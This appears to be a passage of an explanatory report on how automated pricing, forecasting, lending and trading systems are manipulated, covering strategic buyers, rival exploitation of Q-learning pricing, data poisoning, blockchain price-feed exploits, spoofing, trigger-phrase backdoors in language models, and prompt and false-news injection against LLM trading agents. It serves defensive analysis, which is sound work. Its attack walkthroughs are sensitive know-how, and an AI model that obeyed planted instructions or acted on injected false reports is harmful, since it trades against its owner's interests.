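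Chen, Krishnamurthy and Wang (2019), in *Robust Dynamic Assortment Optimization in the Presence of Outlier Customers*, study a seller who decides which products to display to customers with differing preferences, a small share of whom may buy in any pattern at all. Two standard learning methods, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, did badly in their simulation. Both soon favour the products that look best, so a few misleading early customers can push a popular product off the shelf, and later customers have little chance to show that they want it. The remedy is to keep displaying all plausible products at random for longer, and to drop one only when the evidence against it is too strong for the suspected number of outliers to explain. This loses some sales to ordinary customers. The timing matters for a shop that launches products often, since its models are easiest to mislead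 in the first days after a launch.

The attacker's finances give a rough guide for choosing C. If each false order costs the attacker $5 that can't be recovered, and the attack could earn at most $500, an attacker seeking profit has no reason to place more than 100 false orders. If cancellation is free, cost doesn't limit the number of false orders. If false observations make up a constant share of all sales, C and the resulting loss both grow with the number of sales.

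### Buyers who wait or disguise themselves

A corruption budget suits a few attackers among many honest customers, but every regular customer gains from lower prices. In the halving example, a buyer who receives every offer gives up a gain of 0.20 by refusing at 0.50, then gains 0.45 at the next price of 0.25. Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, give the example of a bakery that buys milk every day and bids too low for several days, until the producer's software lowers the price. A check for fake accounts would not catch the bakery, because it is a real customer.

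The producer can make this less worthwhile by waiting before it uses the bakery's data. *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni, 2020) describes such a policy for online advertising auctions in which the seller sets a minimum price for each advertiser. The policy divides time into episodes, each twice as long as the last. It updates its estimates only at the start of each episode, using the auctions from the previous one, so a low bid can't lower a price until the next episode. It bases those estimates on who won each auction and ignores the size of the bids, so bidding slightly too low doesn't distort them if the advertiser still wins.

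The delay works because buyers prefer money now to money later. Suppose a buyer values $1 next week at 90 cents today, and can sacrifice $5 now to save $10 later. If the saving comes after one week, it is worth $9 today and the trick is profitable, but if it comes after eight weeks, it is worth only about $4.30, less than the $5 sacrificed. A large company with cheap credit discounts the future much less. In Golrezaei and colleagues' bound, the part of regret caused by strategic buyers is about 110 times larger if buyers value the next period at 99% of the present one instead of 90%. Huh and Kandasamy note that if a buyer does not discount the future at all, no method can guarantee that losses will grow more slowly than the number of sales.

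Their own remedy has the seller learn only from a secret, random selection of sales and occasionally charge a random price. The bakery can't tell which of its low bids will affect later prices, and any of them might lose it milk at a price it would gladly have paid. The complete algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest, because its computing time rises extremely steeply as the seller demands smaller losses. A seller could still add secret sampling to an ordinary pricing model, but the model would learn more slowly from honest customers. Delay also slows learning, so a hotel that leaves this month's bookings out of its model until next month will be late to notice a real fall in demand.

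Software may soon make it easier for ordinary shoppers to wait strategically. In *Protecting Consumers Against Personalized Pricing*, Dong, Miehling and Langbort (2020) designed an algorithm that tells a shopper whether to buy or keep browsing while a seller learns about them. In simulation, shoppers who used it did better than those who bought at the first acceptable price. Dong and colleagues expect much less benefit against sellers who already use robust methods, but note that many pricing algorithms in use are not built for strategic customers.

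Buyers can also manipulate what the seller knows about them. In *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that Home Depot showed higher prices to Android users, who could avoid them with a browser extension that reports a different device. Loan applicants who overstate their income are a more serious case. Liu and colleagues prove that if the seller ignores such behaviour, regret can grow in direct proportion to the number of sales, the same rate as if prices were random. Under their policy, regret grows only with the square root of the number of sales.

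The policy begins with a period of random prices. Buyers' reports don't affect these prices, so buyers have no reason to lie, and the seller can learn how income or device type relates to what people will pay. Afterwards the seller works out how much buyers will misreport and corrects for it. For example, suppose a shop lowers its price by $2 for every $1,000 by which a customer understates their income. If understating it by *m* thousand dollars costs the customer 10 cents × *m*² in trouble and risk, the customer gains most by understating it by $10,000, which saves $20 and costs $10. A shop that knows these figures can add $10,000 to every reported income.

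The correction is accurate only if customers behave as the model assumes. Anyone who reports honestly pays $20 too much, and the shop may lose them, so it would often be simpler to leave easily altered details, such as device type, out of the price.

### A rival that learns the pricing rule

In Gilbert + Tobin's example, Company A raised Company B's price by raising its own. A rival that doesn't know how a competitor's software responds may be able to find out by experiment. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, tested this in a simulated market where two firms sell the same product. The victim uses Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which price earns the most over time in each situation. The researchers tested three versions from earlier research, each with its own model of how customers respond to prices.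 They first trained the victim against a copy of itself, then froze its pricing rule and replaced the copy with an attacker that had no information about the victim.

The attacker first changes its own price repeatedly and records the victim's response each time. Each firm has 25 price levels, so there are 625 possible pairs of prices. The attacker builds a map of the price the victim will charge next after each pair it can reach. Mapping took at most 1,753 price changes. The attacker then searches the map for the repeating sequence of prices that earns it the most profit. The table gives average profits per round afterwards, in the simulation's units. In the last column, the attacker maximises the two firms' combined profit instead of its own.

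| Victim's algorithm | How customers choose | Victim's profit under attack | Attacker's profit | Profit of each firm if the attacker maximises the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TES | All buy from the cheaper firm | 0.000 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| KLN | They buy from the cheaper firm, but fewer buy at high prices | 0.000 | 0.243 | 0.091 |
| CAL | The cheaper firm gets more customers, but not all | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.255 |

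Rocher and colleagues illustrate the TES result with a medicine that costs €1 to supply. The attacker leads the victim to charge €21 and charges €16 itself. All 100 customers buy from the attacker, which makes a profit of €1,500, while the victim earns nothing.

A firm whose profit falls to zero will switch off or retrain its software, and retraining restored the victim's profit. When both sides kept adapting, their profits slowly fell. The attacker may therefore prefer to raise prices for everybody, which harms customers but gives the victim no reason to complain. Profit alarms are unlikely to catch another variant, in which the attacker kept the victim's profit within 0.04 of its earlier level and still earned 0.600 against TES, 0.360 against CAL and 0.186 against KLN. The victim could discover this only by comparing its profit with the attacker's, which a real firm usually can't see.

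The speed of such an attack depends on how often the victim changes its prices. If it responds every five minutes, 1,753 changes take about six days. The hotel responds once an hour, so the same exploration would take 73 days. But the hotel simply passes on half of any change in the median, and a rival could work out that rule in only a few experiments.

Real markets are harder to map than this simulated one, in which demand depended only on price and contained no randomness. The attacker also waited until the victim had stopped learning. Rocher and colleagues suggest that an attacker could start earlier and train the victim to charge high prices, which would be true poisoning, but they did not test this. Their one example from a real market was an accident. In 2011 the price of a book about flies reached $23.7 million on Amazon because one seller's software always charged about 1.27 times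 another seller's price, and the other seller's software raised its own price in response. The case shows how far fixed rules can push a price without supervision, but it isn't evidence that rivals exploit such rules on purpose.

### Fake bookings and false shortages

Most pricing models fit a curve to many past sales rather than searching by halving. One false booking therefore has a small effect, which depends on where the booking falls on the curve. The hotel's inventory of inputs is missing one entry, the effect of false bookings after retraining. A simplified model shows what a test of that effect might find.

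Suppose the hotel sells 80 rooms on nights when it charges $140 and 70 on nights when it charges $160. On a straight line through those two points, revenue is highest at $150, where the hotel sells 75 rooms and earns $11,250. Now suppose a rival books rooms under false names and never arrives, and the hotel leaves those bookings in its training records.

| False bookings per night | Price after retraining | Real revenue per night | Loss per night |
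|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 | $11,250 | None |
| Two, only on $160 nights | $170 | $11,050 | $200 |
| Five, only on $160 nights | $230 | $8,050 | $3,200 |
| Five on every night | $155 | $11,237.50 | $12.50 |

If a rival places five false bookings on each of a hotel's expensive nights, guests look half as sensitive to price as they are. Placing five on every night takes twice as many bookings but does almost no harm, because it raises the estimated demand line without changing its slope. The hotel should therefore check whether suspicious bookings cluster at particular prices, as well as count them.

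The example is exaggerated in some ways. A cautious system would not jump to $230 when it had never tried a price above $160, and a model with many price levels would be less sensitive to any one of them. This kind of model can also recover, since new records would show few guests at the higher price. But the hotel retrains only monthly, and the rival can keep booking. An employee would probably notice within days that the hotel was two-thirds empty at $230, but might mistake a loss of $200 a night at $170 for a slow season.

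In May 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport faked shortages by switching off their apps together shortly before flights landed. Fares rose, and the drivers then logged back in to collect them. Holding airline seats without paying would work similarly if the airline's software counts held seats as sold. Both tactics manipulate current inputs, and the fare can return to normal as soon as the drivers reappear. Showing lasting poisoning would require evidence that the firm's model had trained on the false shortages and continued to set higher fares without them.

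None of the evidence described here confirms such lasting damage to a commercial pricing model. The studies consist of proofs, simulations and experiments on stored data, and the airport report covers only fares at the time of the trick. Firms that find a case have little reason to publish it, and many would miss it because the result looks like an ordinary error in the model's demand estimates.

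### Poisoned demand forecasts

Forecasting models learn from records much as the hotel's curve does, and researchers have tested attacks on them more directly. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was an early systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, which fits straight lines to data. Its datasets included loans and house prices. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) reports that adding 2% false records to medical data raised a model's mean squared error to 150%. If that means 150% of its normal level, the typical error grew by about 22%, because the measure squares each error.

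An attacker who wants money can target a single forecast and has little use for a large average error. For example, someone who hopes to buy a retailer's surplus umbrellas cheaply needs only the umbrella forecast to be wrong. If the retailer forecasts sales of 1,000 products with an average error of 10%, and the error in the umbrella forecast rises to 40%, the average rises to just 10.03%, a change no one would notice on a chart of overall accuracy.

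*Mind the Intention* (2026) describes an attack on electricity networks in which the attacker chooses a desired decision, then works out which forecast would cause it. The poisoned model forecasts normally until a trigger pattern appears in recent data. The attacker needs to observe the inputs and outputs of the forecasting model and the planning software, but does not need to know how the model works. Shops differ from power grids, but their owners should likewise test whether altered records change the order or the price, as well as the average forecast error.

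Alarms that look for sudden changes can miss an attacker who alters data gradually. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021) considers a supermarket that uses a sales forecast to choose its weekend stock of a product, while a monitor compares incoming sales with the forecast. The attack that reduced the order without triggering the monitor lowered recorded demand gradually over the three previous weekends. For example, a shop might expect each weekend's sales to match the last and set an alarm for any drop of more than 15%. If false records show sales falling from 100 to 88, 77 and then 68, each drop is only about 12%, so the alarm stays off while the forecast falls by almost a third. Comparing sales with the same month last year would expose the decline. Such an attack is not always possible. In one variant of the supermarket problem, the researchers found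 no way to reduce the order without alerting the monitor.

Some papers use the word "poisoning" more broadly. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Autoregressive Models*, the forecasting model is fixed and the attacker alters the recent values it forecasts from. This is input manipulation, and the forecast recovers without retraining once the correct values return.

### Poisoned language models

Pricing agents built on language models have a second set of training data, the text used to train the language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a chosen trigger phrase appeared, even though the largest models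 were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Adding 250 false bookings to a hotel's records would not necessarily corrupt its pricing model, because genuine bookings contradict the false ones. The trigger phrase, by contrast, appeared only in the poisoned documents, so no clean text contradicted them. If a hotel has 25,000 genuine records of weekday nights, 250 false ones make up about 1% of the evidence. The danger is greater where genuine records are scarce, for example on New Year's Eve, when a handful of false bookings might outnumber the real ones at a given price.

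The experiment also didn't test whether poisoned text can make an agent choose a bad price, or whether the attacker would profit if it did. Its models were much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Even if the attack worked, an attacker would have to plant the documents before training and wait for a hotel to adopt the finished model, whereas slanted text on a page the agent reads today could affect tomorrow's price.

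## False prices in automated lending and trading

An automated lender bases the size of each loan on the price of the collateral, so a false price can empty the lender within seconds. On a blockchain, an ordinary purchase may be enough to change that price.

### How one purchase changes a quoted price

Many tokens trade mainly through pools. A pool is a program that holds two assets, such as a token and a digital dollar, and swaps one for the other with anyone who asks. Nobody sets its prices by hand. In a common design, the program keeps the product of its two holdings constant:

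*tokens in the pool × dollars in the pool = constant*

*quoted price = dollars in the pool ÷ tokens in the pool*

A pool with 1,000 tokens and $1,000 quotes a price of $1 per token, and the product of the two balances is 1,000,000. If someone spends $1,000 on tokens and there are no fees, the pool then holds $2,000. To keep the product the same, it must hold 1,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 500 tokens, so the buyer receives the other 500. The buyer paid an average of $2 per token, but the pool now quotes 2,000 ÷ 500 = $4.

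| Size of purchase | Dollars in the pool | Tokens left | Quoted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 1,000 | $1.00 |
| $155 | $1,155 | 866 | $1.33 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 500 | $4.00 |
| $9,000 | $10,000 | 100 | $100.00 |

The quoted price rises with the square of the dollars in the pool, so ten times the dollars produce a hundred times the price. In a pool a thousand times larger, each of these purchases would have to be a thousand times larger to move the price as much.

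Suppose a lender lends 75% of the value of collateral, which it calculates from this pool's price. An attacker owns 2,000 tokens worth $1 each, which should support a loan of $1,500. The attacker pledges them, then spends $1,000 to buy 500 more tokens from the pool, which raises the price to $4. The lender now values the collateral at $8,000 and lends $6,000. The attacker sells the 500 tokens back to the pool for $1,000, which returns the price to $1, and never repays the loan. The lender is left with collateral worth $2,000 for its $6,000 loan, and the attacker has gained the $4,000 difference.

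The pool followed its formula, the feed accurately reported the pool's quote, and the lender applied its usual percentage, so nobody had to break into any system. Before other costs, a borrower can profit by abandoning the collateral once the quote is more than a third above the real price, which takes a purchase of about $155 in this pool.

Other traders have a reason to correct the price, since they can sell tokens worth $1 for much more. If one of them sold 500 tokens to the pool before the attacker did, that trader would collect the $1,000 and leave the attacker with 500 tokens worth $500. The attacker would still make $3,500. Nobody can intervene if the whole attack fits into one transaction. If it takes several, the attacker may be able to flood the pool with transactions so that others can't trade until the price feed updates, as the security company OtterSec warns in *The $200m bluff*.

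Deep pools are also less safe than they look, because an attacker can fund the purchase with a flash loan, which is unsecured and repaid within the same transaction. If the attack fails, the attacker loses only the transaction fee. *Flash Crash for Cash* (Oosthoek, 2021) covers 20 security incidents from the early boom in blockchain finance. Nine involved a weakness in how a project used a price feed, and six of those nine projects lost money. The lender bZx, which relied on a single price source, lost money on two consecutive days in February 2020.

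A correct token price doesn't always prevent lenders from overvaluing collateral. Some lenders accept shares in a pool as collateral and value each share by adding up what the pool contains. OtterSec's example implies a pool with $1,500 and 10 units of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, at $150 each. If the pool has ten shares, each is worth $300. If someone swaps $1,500 for five SOL, the pool holds $3,000 in dollars and $750 in SOL, and each share appears to be worth $375. Swapping $998,500 instead raises the apparent value to more than $100,000 a share, even though the lender still uses the correct SOL price. The attacker can reverse the swap after borrowing against the shares.

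### When almost nobody is trading

In February 2026 an attacker did much the same to YieldBlox, a lender on the Stellar blockchain. The collateral was USTRY, a token worth about $1.05. According to Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar*, the firm that normally posted offers to buy and sell the token had withdrawn them, and trading volume was below $1 an hour. A single trade pushed the price above $100, and the attacker borrowed $10.2 million. Reflector, the company behind the price feed, said it had "quoted correct prices". Someone had traded at that price, but the lender needed to know what it could sell the collateral for.

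The lending platform Tectonic had a similar weakness. White's *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* describes how an attacker drove up the price of the platform's own thinly traded token and borrowed more than $75 million against it. The attacker moved only about $6 million to another blockchain before the operators halted Cronos.

### Bonzo Lend and an unsigned price

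On 11 July 2026, Bonzo Lend, a lender on the Hedera blockchain, lost about $9 million even though the market price of the collateral never moved. An attacker had sent a false report to the price feed.

The collateral was a token called SAUCE, and a company called Supra supplied its price. A committee signs each of Supra's price updates with a secret key, and a program called a verifier checks the signature before storing the price. The attacker's update named a committee for which the verifier had no key. The verifier should have rejected the update, but its lookup for the missing key returned all zeros. The signature in the update was also all zeros, so the two sides of the equation in the check were equal, and the verifier accepted the price.

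The security firm QuillAudits gives a timeline in *Bonzo Finance $9.05M Oracle Verifier Zero-Signature Exploit (Explained)* (2026), and The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026) summarises the lender's preliminary incident report.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:39:53 | The attacker pledges 250 SAUCE, worth about $3 |
| About 00:40:00 | The attacker submits a price update with a normal value, probably as a test |
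| 00:51:39 | The attacker submits a price roughly a trillion times too high |
| 00:51:47 | The attacker borrows 6.63 million USDC, a token worth $1 |
| 00:51:57 | The attacker borrows 34.5 million WHBAR, worth about $2.4 million |
| 01:11 to 01:36 | A second person borrows about $1 million |
| 01:36 | Supra's next scheduled update restores the real price |
| 01:41 | Bonzo pauses lending |

Correction took about 44 minutes, measured from the first loan to the restored price. But the attacker had finished 18 seconds after submitting the false price, so even a response within one minute would have saved none of the $9.05 million. It could have prevented only the later loans of about $1 million, which the second borrower contacted Bonzo and promised to return. A routine update, rather than staff, replaced the false price five minutes before the pause.

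Bonzo had paid for security reviews, but they did not cover the program with the flaw, Supra's verifier. Rekt's *Bonzo Finance*, published on a site whose authors are anonymous, notes that the audit firm Halborn had examined Bonzo's own contracts. Bonzo also offered rewards for reports of flaws, but excluded other companies' programs, including the verifier. Supra's chief executive said the flaw had been publicly visible for two years. Protos' *Supra patched oracle on 11 other chains before $9M Hedera exploit* cites an analysis of blockchain records showing that Supra had upgraded its verifier on 11 other blockchains between 29 June and 3 July. An attacker could have discovered the flaw by comparing the repaired versions with the old one, although nobody has shown that this happened.

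SAUCE had no second price source, but a rule that rejected any price more than ten times the previous price would still have stopped this update.

### Nostra and the average of two prices

Two months later, Nostra, a lender on the Starknet blockchain, lent about $3.5 million against almost worthless collateral, even though it had two sources for the price of its own token, NSTR. Nostra confirmed the amount on 17 September 2026. Six days later it had still not published a full report, and Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) reconstructed the attack from outside investigators' work.

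The attacker opened a new pool for trading NSTR against a token tied to bitcoin. The attacker supplied only the bitcoin token, about 1.5 units, at a price far from NSTR's usual one. The market-data site GeckoTerminal appears to have used the new pool as a price reference for NSTR. A small purchase then raised the pool's quote from a fraction of a cent to just over $99. The price feed, run by the company Pragma, combined this quote with a genuine one from about 11 minutes earlier.

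An independent researcher who uses the name Sprunky calculated that the resulting price was about 8,306 times too high. That is consistent with simple averaging, because the midpoint between $99 and a fraction of a cent is about $50, which is 8,306 times 0.6 cents. Taking the median would not have helped, because the median of two numbers is their average. A second source protects a lender only if the software does not act when the two sources disagree.

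The same researcher put the real value of the collateral at $421, which is probably a little low. Multiplying $421 by 8,306 gives $3.5 million, the entire loan, but a lender that advances only part of the value of collateral would have required more. Any error hardly changes the loss, since even $1,000 of collateral would have covered less than 0.03% of the loan.

Nostra had some warning. In March 2025 it had stopped lending against two other tokens after its feed overstated their value about threefold, and it admitted then that it had no fallback price source. Pragma says it had told Nostra that the NSTR feed was high-risk. Simply comparing the loan with the estimated value of all NSTR in circulation, about $550,000, would also have exposed the problem, because the loan was more than six times that amount.

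### False prices on a trading platform

Attackers can also profit directly by trading on false prices. Ostium is an exchange where customers bet on the prices of currencies, shares and commodities, and a shared fund called a vault pays the winners. On 15 July 2026 an attacker submitted false bitcoin prices, opened bets at one price and closed them at a better one. The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026) reports that the attacker made a profit of about $898 on a $100 test bet, then placed larger bets that brought the total to $23.75 million. Ostium says its automated monitoring prevented further withdrawals.

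In this case, the attacker had to break in because Ostium's systems accepted prices only from approved sources. A firm that restricts who can submit prices must also protect the computers that submit them. Both this attacker and Bonzo's ran a small test first. Bonzo's attacker ran the test more than 11 minutes before the theft, and the theft itself took far less time than that.

### Configuration errors

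On 15 February 2026, Moonwell, another blockchain lender, mispriced a token because of an error in a settings change, not an attack on its price feed. Moonwell accepted cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 units of the currency ether. Ether cost nearly $2,000, so one cbETH was worth about $2,200. The new settings failed to multiply the ratio of 1.12 by ether's dollar price and used the ratio itself as the price in dollars.

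A lending program usually lets anyone repay the debt of a borrower whose collateral has lost too much value and take the collateral in return. Traders run bots that constantly search for such loans. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, bots began seizing cbETH in the same block, or batch of transactions, in which the change took effect. They took 1,096 units, worth about $2.4 million in total, for roughly $1 each.

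The company that managed Moonwell's risks noticed the error and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost zero within four minutes. But correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and bots kept seizing collateral in the meantime. Almost all of the correction time was therefore in its last stage, shutdown, and an owner who measures only how quickly staff notice a problem would miss this delay.

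Attackers have moved quickly in other cases too. In November 2025 a faulty feed had given Moonwell a price of about $5.8 billion for a different token. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that an attacker began borrowing within 30 seconds. A smaller lender, Ploutos Money, changed its program to use bitcoin's price for USDC, a token worth $1. Protos' *DeFi exploiter targets lending protocols with oracle tricks* describes a borrower who pledged eight USDC and took out 187 units of ether one block after the change took effect. If bitcoin cost $65,000, the program valued that $8 deposit at $520,000.

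Ploutos is weaker evidence of how fast outsiders react. The security firm BlockSec suggested that the attacker had been watching for changes, but many commenters suspected an insider, and the project appears to have deleted its website. Someone who knew about the error in advance could have prepared the loan. The bots in the Moonwell case did not need inside knowledge, because they constantly search for cheap collateral, whether or not the low price is a mistake. An owner should therefore compare the price from any new configuration with a known market price before the change goes live.

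### Why loss estimates differ

Published losses for these cases often measure different things.

| Case | Lower figure | Higher figure | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonzo Lend | $9.05 million | $10.06 million | The higher figure includes the loans that the second borrower promised to return |
| Nostra | $3.48 million | About $3.5 million | Investigators traced slightly less than Nostra's rounded total |
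| Ostium | $18 million | $23.75 million | The lower figure is an early estimate by outsiders |
| Moonwell, February 2026 | $1.78 million | $2.68 million | The first counts loans that nobody will repay, the second borrowers' losses |
| Ploutos | $388,000 | Almost $400,000 | Rounding |
| YieldBlox | About $2.7 million | $10.2 million | Stellar's operators froze tokens worth $7.5 million |
| Tectonic | About $6 million | More than $75 million | The first counts what the attacker moved off the blockchain, the second everything borrowed |

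MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident* (2026) gives the higher Moonwell figure and counts 181 affected borrowers. Adding the two Moonwell figures would probably count some money twice. For example, a borrower who pledged one cbETH worth $2,200 and borrowed $1,500 lost the collateral but still had the $1,500. If the borrower never repays, the borrower loses $700 and the lender loses about $1,500, so the total loss is about $2,200, not $3,700.

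A lender should estimate its exposure as the amount an attacker could borrow. YieldBlox and Tectonic had smaller losses only because other people could freeze tokens or halt a blockchain.

### From price feeds to program logic

Attackers can also rob these lenders by exploiting flaws in a program's logic. Chowdhary (2026), in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*, describes a study by Tim Hall of the University of Winchester and Remo Stieger, a former risk analyst. They examined 72 flash-loan attacks that took $1.211 billion between February 2020 and July 2024, and divided them into those that manipulated a price feed and those that exploited a logic flaw. Price-feed manipulation accounted for 72% of losses up to January 2022 and 45% afterwards, and logic flaws accounted for the rest.

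These shares depend heavily on a few large thefts. Attacks of at least $10 million caused more than 88% of the losses, and the largest, at $197 million, was 16% of the total. One or two such attacks in the later period could account for much of the change. A smaller share also doesn't mean that price-feed attacks became rarer or less costly, because each share is a percentage of that period's total losses.

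The study ends two years before the Bonzo and Nostra attacks, and would have excluded both because neither used a flash loan. The two categories are also hard to separate. The Bonzo attacker submitted a false price, but could do so only because the program that checked it had a logic flaw. Moonwell's missing multiplication was a logic flaw that produced a false price. A lender that tests only the quality of its market data could miss both flaws.

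False prices also account for a fairly small share of blockchain theft. Protos' *More oracle exploits as Ostium loses over $20M* puts losses in blockchain finance at over $900 million for the first half of 2026, and attributes more than 80% to stolen keys and attacks on bridges, which move assets between blockchains.

### Fixed rules and AI

Most, and perhaps all, of these lenders used fixed rules rather than AI. QuillAudits says Bonzo's contracts calculated the value of collateral "exactly as designed", which means they multiplied a quantity by a price. These cases are therefore not evidence that attackers have fooled an AI model into making a bad loan.

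AI helped write the code for Moonwell, and the code change named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, did not catch the missing multiplication, and neither did the human reviewers or the members who approved the change with 99.1% of the vote. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* notes that the auditor who first blamed Claude later said senior developers could have made the same mistake, and criticised the lack of testing instead. In the Bonzo case, Supra's chief executive said "AI-assisted hacking" had found the flaw. He had a reason to present the attack as unusually sophisticated, and the published accounts contain no evidence for his claim.

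The cases do apply to AI systems that act on a single number. If a model's only information about a token is a price of $50, it has no more basis for rejecting that price than a fixed rule does. A model that also received the trading volume, the previous price and the token's total value might well have refused the Nostra loan, but a simple program with the same information would have refused it too. Replacing the rule with a model would help only if someone also gave the model that information and the power to refuse loans.

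The hotel's owner can learn from these cases how quickly outsiders might exploit an error, but not how likely they are to try. Blockchain lenders publish their code, pay anyone who meets the conditions and can rarely recall the money. The hotel, by contrast, publishes none of its pricing rules, and someone who tricks it into charging $60 gets a cheap room rather than $9 million.

### Spoofing

Some trading models learn from other people's orders, which exposes them to a different kind of false signal. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the standing offers to buy and sell at each price. When buyers want many more shares than sellers are offering, the price often rises soon after, so a model trained on past order books may learn to buy when it sees this pattern. Traders can exploit this through spoofing, a crime in the United States in which they place orders they mean to cancel before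 anyone accepts them.

Suppose a share trades at about $10, with offers to buy 1,000 shares at $9.99 and to sell 1,000 at $10.01. One common measure of the pressure on the price is

*imbalance = (shares wanted − shares offered) ÷ (shares wanted + shares offered)*

The imbalance here starts at zero, with orders to buy 1,000 shares and orders to sell 1,000. A spoofer who owns 2,000 shares then places a false order to buy 8,000 more at $9.98. Other buyers are offering a cent more, so sellers will go to them first and the false order will probably not be filled. The imbalance rises to (9,000 − 1,000) ÷ 10,000, or 0.8. A model that has learned to predict a price rise at this level starts buying, which pushes the price up to $10.05. The spoofer sells the 2,000 shares to the model at that price and cancels the false order. The price falls back to $10, so the spoofer has gained $100 and the model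 has lost $100. A program could repeat this 200 times a day and make $20,000.

The model learned a pattern that was correct in the past, when most orders were genuine and large buying interest preceded price rises. Every order in the book is real in the sense that someone could accept it, and this is the spoofer's main risk. If a large seller arrives before the spoofer cancels, the spoofer has to buy up to 8,000 shares for up to $79,840. Without that risk, the false order would cost almost nothing.

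A lender's fixed rule based only on the latest price would not be affected by the false order until somebody traded because of it. A model that uses the whole order book responds sooner, so it earns money on genuine orders and loses money on false ones. The owner could train the model only on completed trades, but would lose any information in the genuine orders.

The owner can measure the exposure with the same replay test used for any other input, by adding one large order that disappears after a few seconds and counting how many extra shares the model buys. Repeating the test with larger orders shows how much a spoofer would have to risk to move the model. The test leaves out other traders, whose buying could push the price further, so it is better to treat the measured loss as a minimum.

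## False news given to AI trading agents

One false report on a public website may change what a news-reading trading agent buys or sells, so the attacker risks almost no money, unlike in spoofing.

### Following instructions to a wrong decision

Suppose an owner tells an agent to sell a company's shares when serious bad news about the company appears. In an information injection attack, someone posts an invented report that police have arrested the chief executive, and the agent sells. The agent has done what its owner asked, and selling would have been reasonable if the report had been true.

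A prompt injection works only if the model follows a stranger's instructions over its owner's, and developers train models to refuse such instructions. They can't train a trading agent to ignore reports of arrests in the same way, because it would also ignore the true ones. True and false reports may have identical wording, so the agent needs information from another source to tell them apart.

### About 10,000 decisions on 15 stocks

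In October 2026 Wang and Saxena compared the two kinds of attack in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, using historical prices for 15 US stocks and a simulated account. Their reference agent is about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each decision, the model receives the share price, technical indicators such as moving averages, the agent's position and cash, and a block of news. Its instructions are to trade with the trend and hold only one stock at a time. It outputs buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. The attacker can post text that ends up in the news block but knows nothing about the model or its instructions.

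The researchers first recorded what the agent decided without any false text. They counted an attack as successful if adding the text changed the action or the number of shares. When they repeated the decisions 150 times without an attack, nothing changed, so random variation in the model's answers doesn't explain the successes.

| Attack | Text added to the news | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Information injection | An invented fact | 79.1% |
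| | Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| | Several invented sources that agree | 61.6% |
| | A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| | Vague claims about market sentiment | 50.7% |
| | *Average* | *61.7%* |
| Prompt injection | A false claim of authority | 22.8% |
| | Replacement instructions | 16.9% |
| | Orders to ignore trading limits | 8.9% |
| | Orders to misuse tools | 6.7% |
| | *Average* | *13.8%* |

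The averages come from 3,750 runs with false information and 3,000 with planted instructions. The agent had no tools to misuse, so it is fairer to leave out prompt injections that attempt tool misuse. The remaining injections average 16.2%, and false information still succeeds 3.8 times as often. The two attacks also overlap slightly, because the one-sided selections told the agent to consider only the evidence listed, which is an instruction. Without those selections, the average for false information would be 64%.

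The researchers used simple planted instructions and did not refine them, so the 14% figure is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could achieve. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions worked better than false news against a team of agents that traded bitcoin and four technology stocks, the reverse of the earlier result. With one item in ten corrupted, instructions hidden in social media posts moved 24% to 30% of decisions to the attacker's target, and false news moved 19% to 22%. The difference could be due to chance. An owner therefore has no good reason to test for only one of the two attacks.

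### Which reports worked, and when

Two invented reports of about 30 words each changed the trading decision on all 15 stocks in every run. One described an executive's arrest and the other a resignation over inflated revenue. In a test on three stocks, adding up to 240 other headlines made no difference. But those headlines were general market commentary, and the researchers did not test a genuine article that contradicted the false report.

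Small changes in wording had large effects. When the researchers removed either the source or the signs of urgency from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. Describing reports as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%. The model had no way to check the claim and apparently responded to the report's style. Deleting every urgent, well-sourced claim from the feed would be a poor defence, because journalists write genuine breaking news in the same style. The evidence is also limited, since the researchers tried each version of a report only five times, on one stock.

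In a separate set of 990 runs, they varied the event in the report. Invented regulatory news succeeded 67% of the time and vague stories about sentiment 26%. Of the 543 successes, 474 moved the agent to the action the attacker wanted. Most of the others cancelled a planned purchase when the attacker wanted a sale, which still helps someone betting that the price will fall. Reports that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions.

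Whether the false news worked also depended on what the agent was about to do. Invented indicators changed 91% of hold decisions but only 12% of buy decisions, because the real indicators in the agent's input already supported buying. Invented facts changed 69% of hold decisions and every buy decision.

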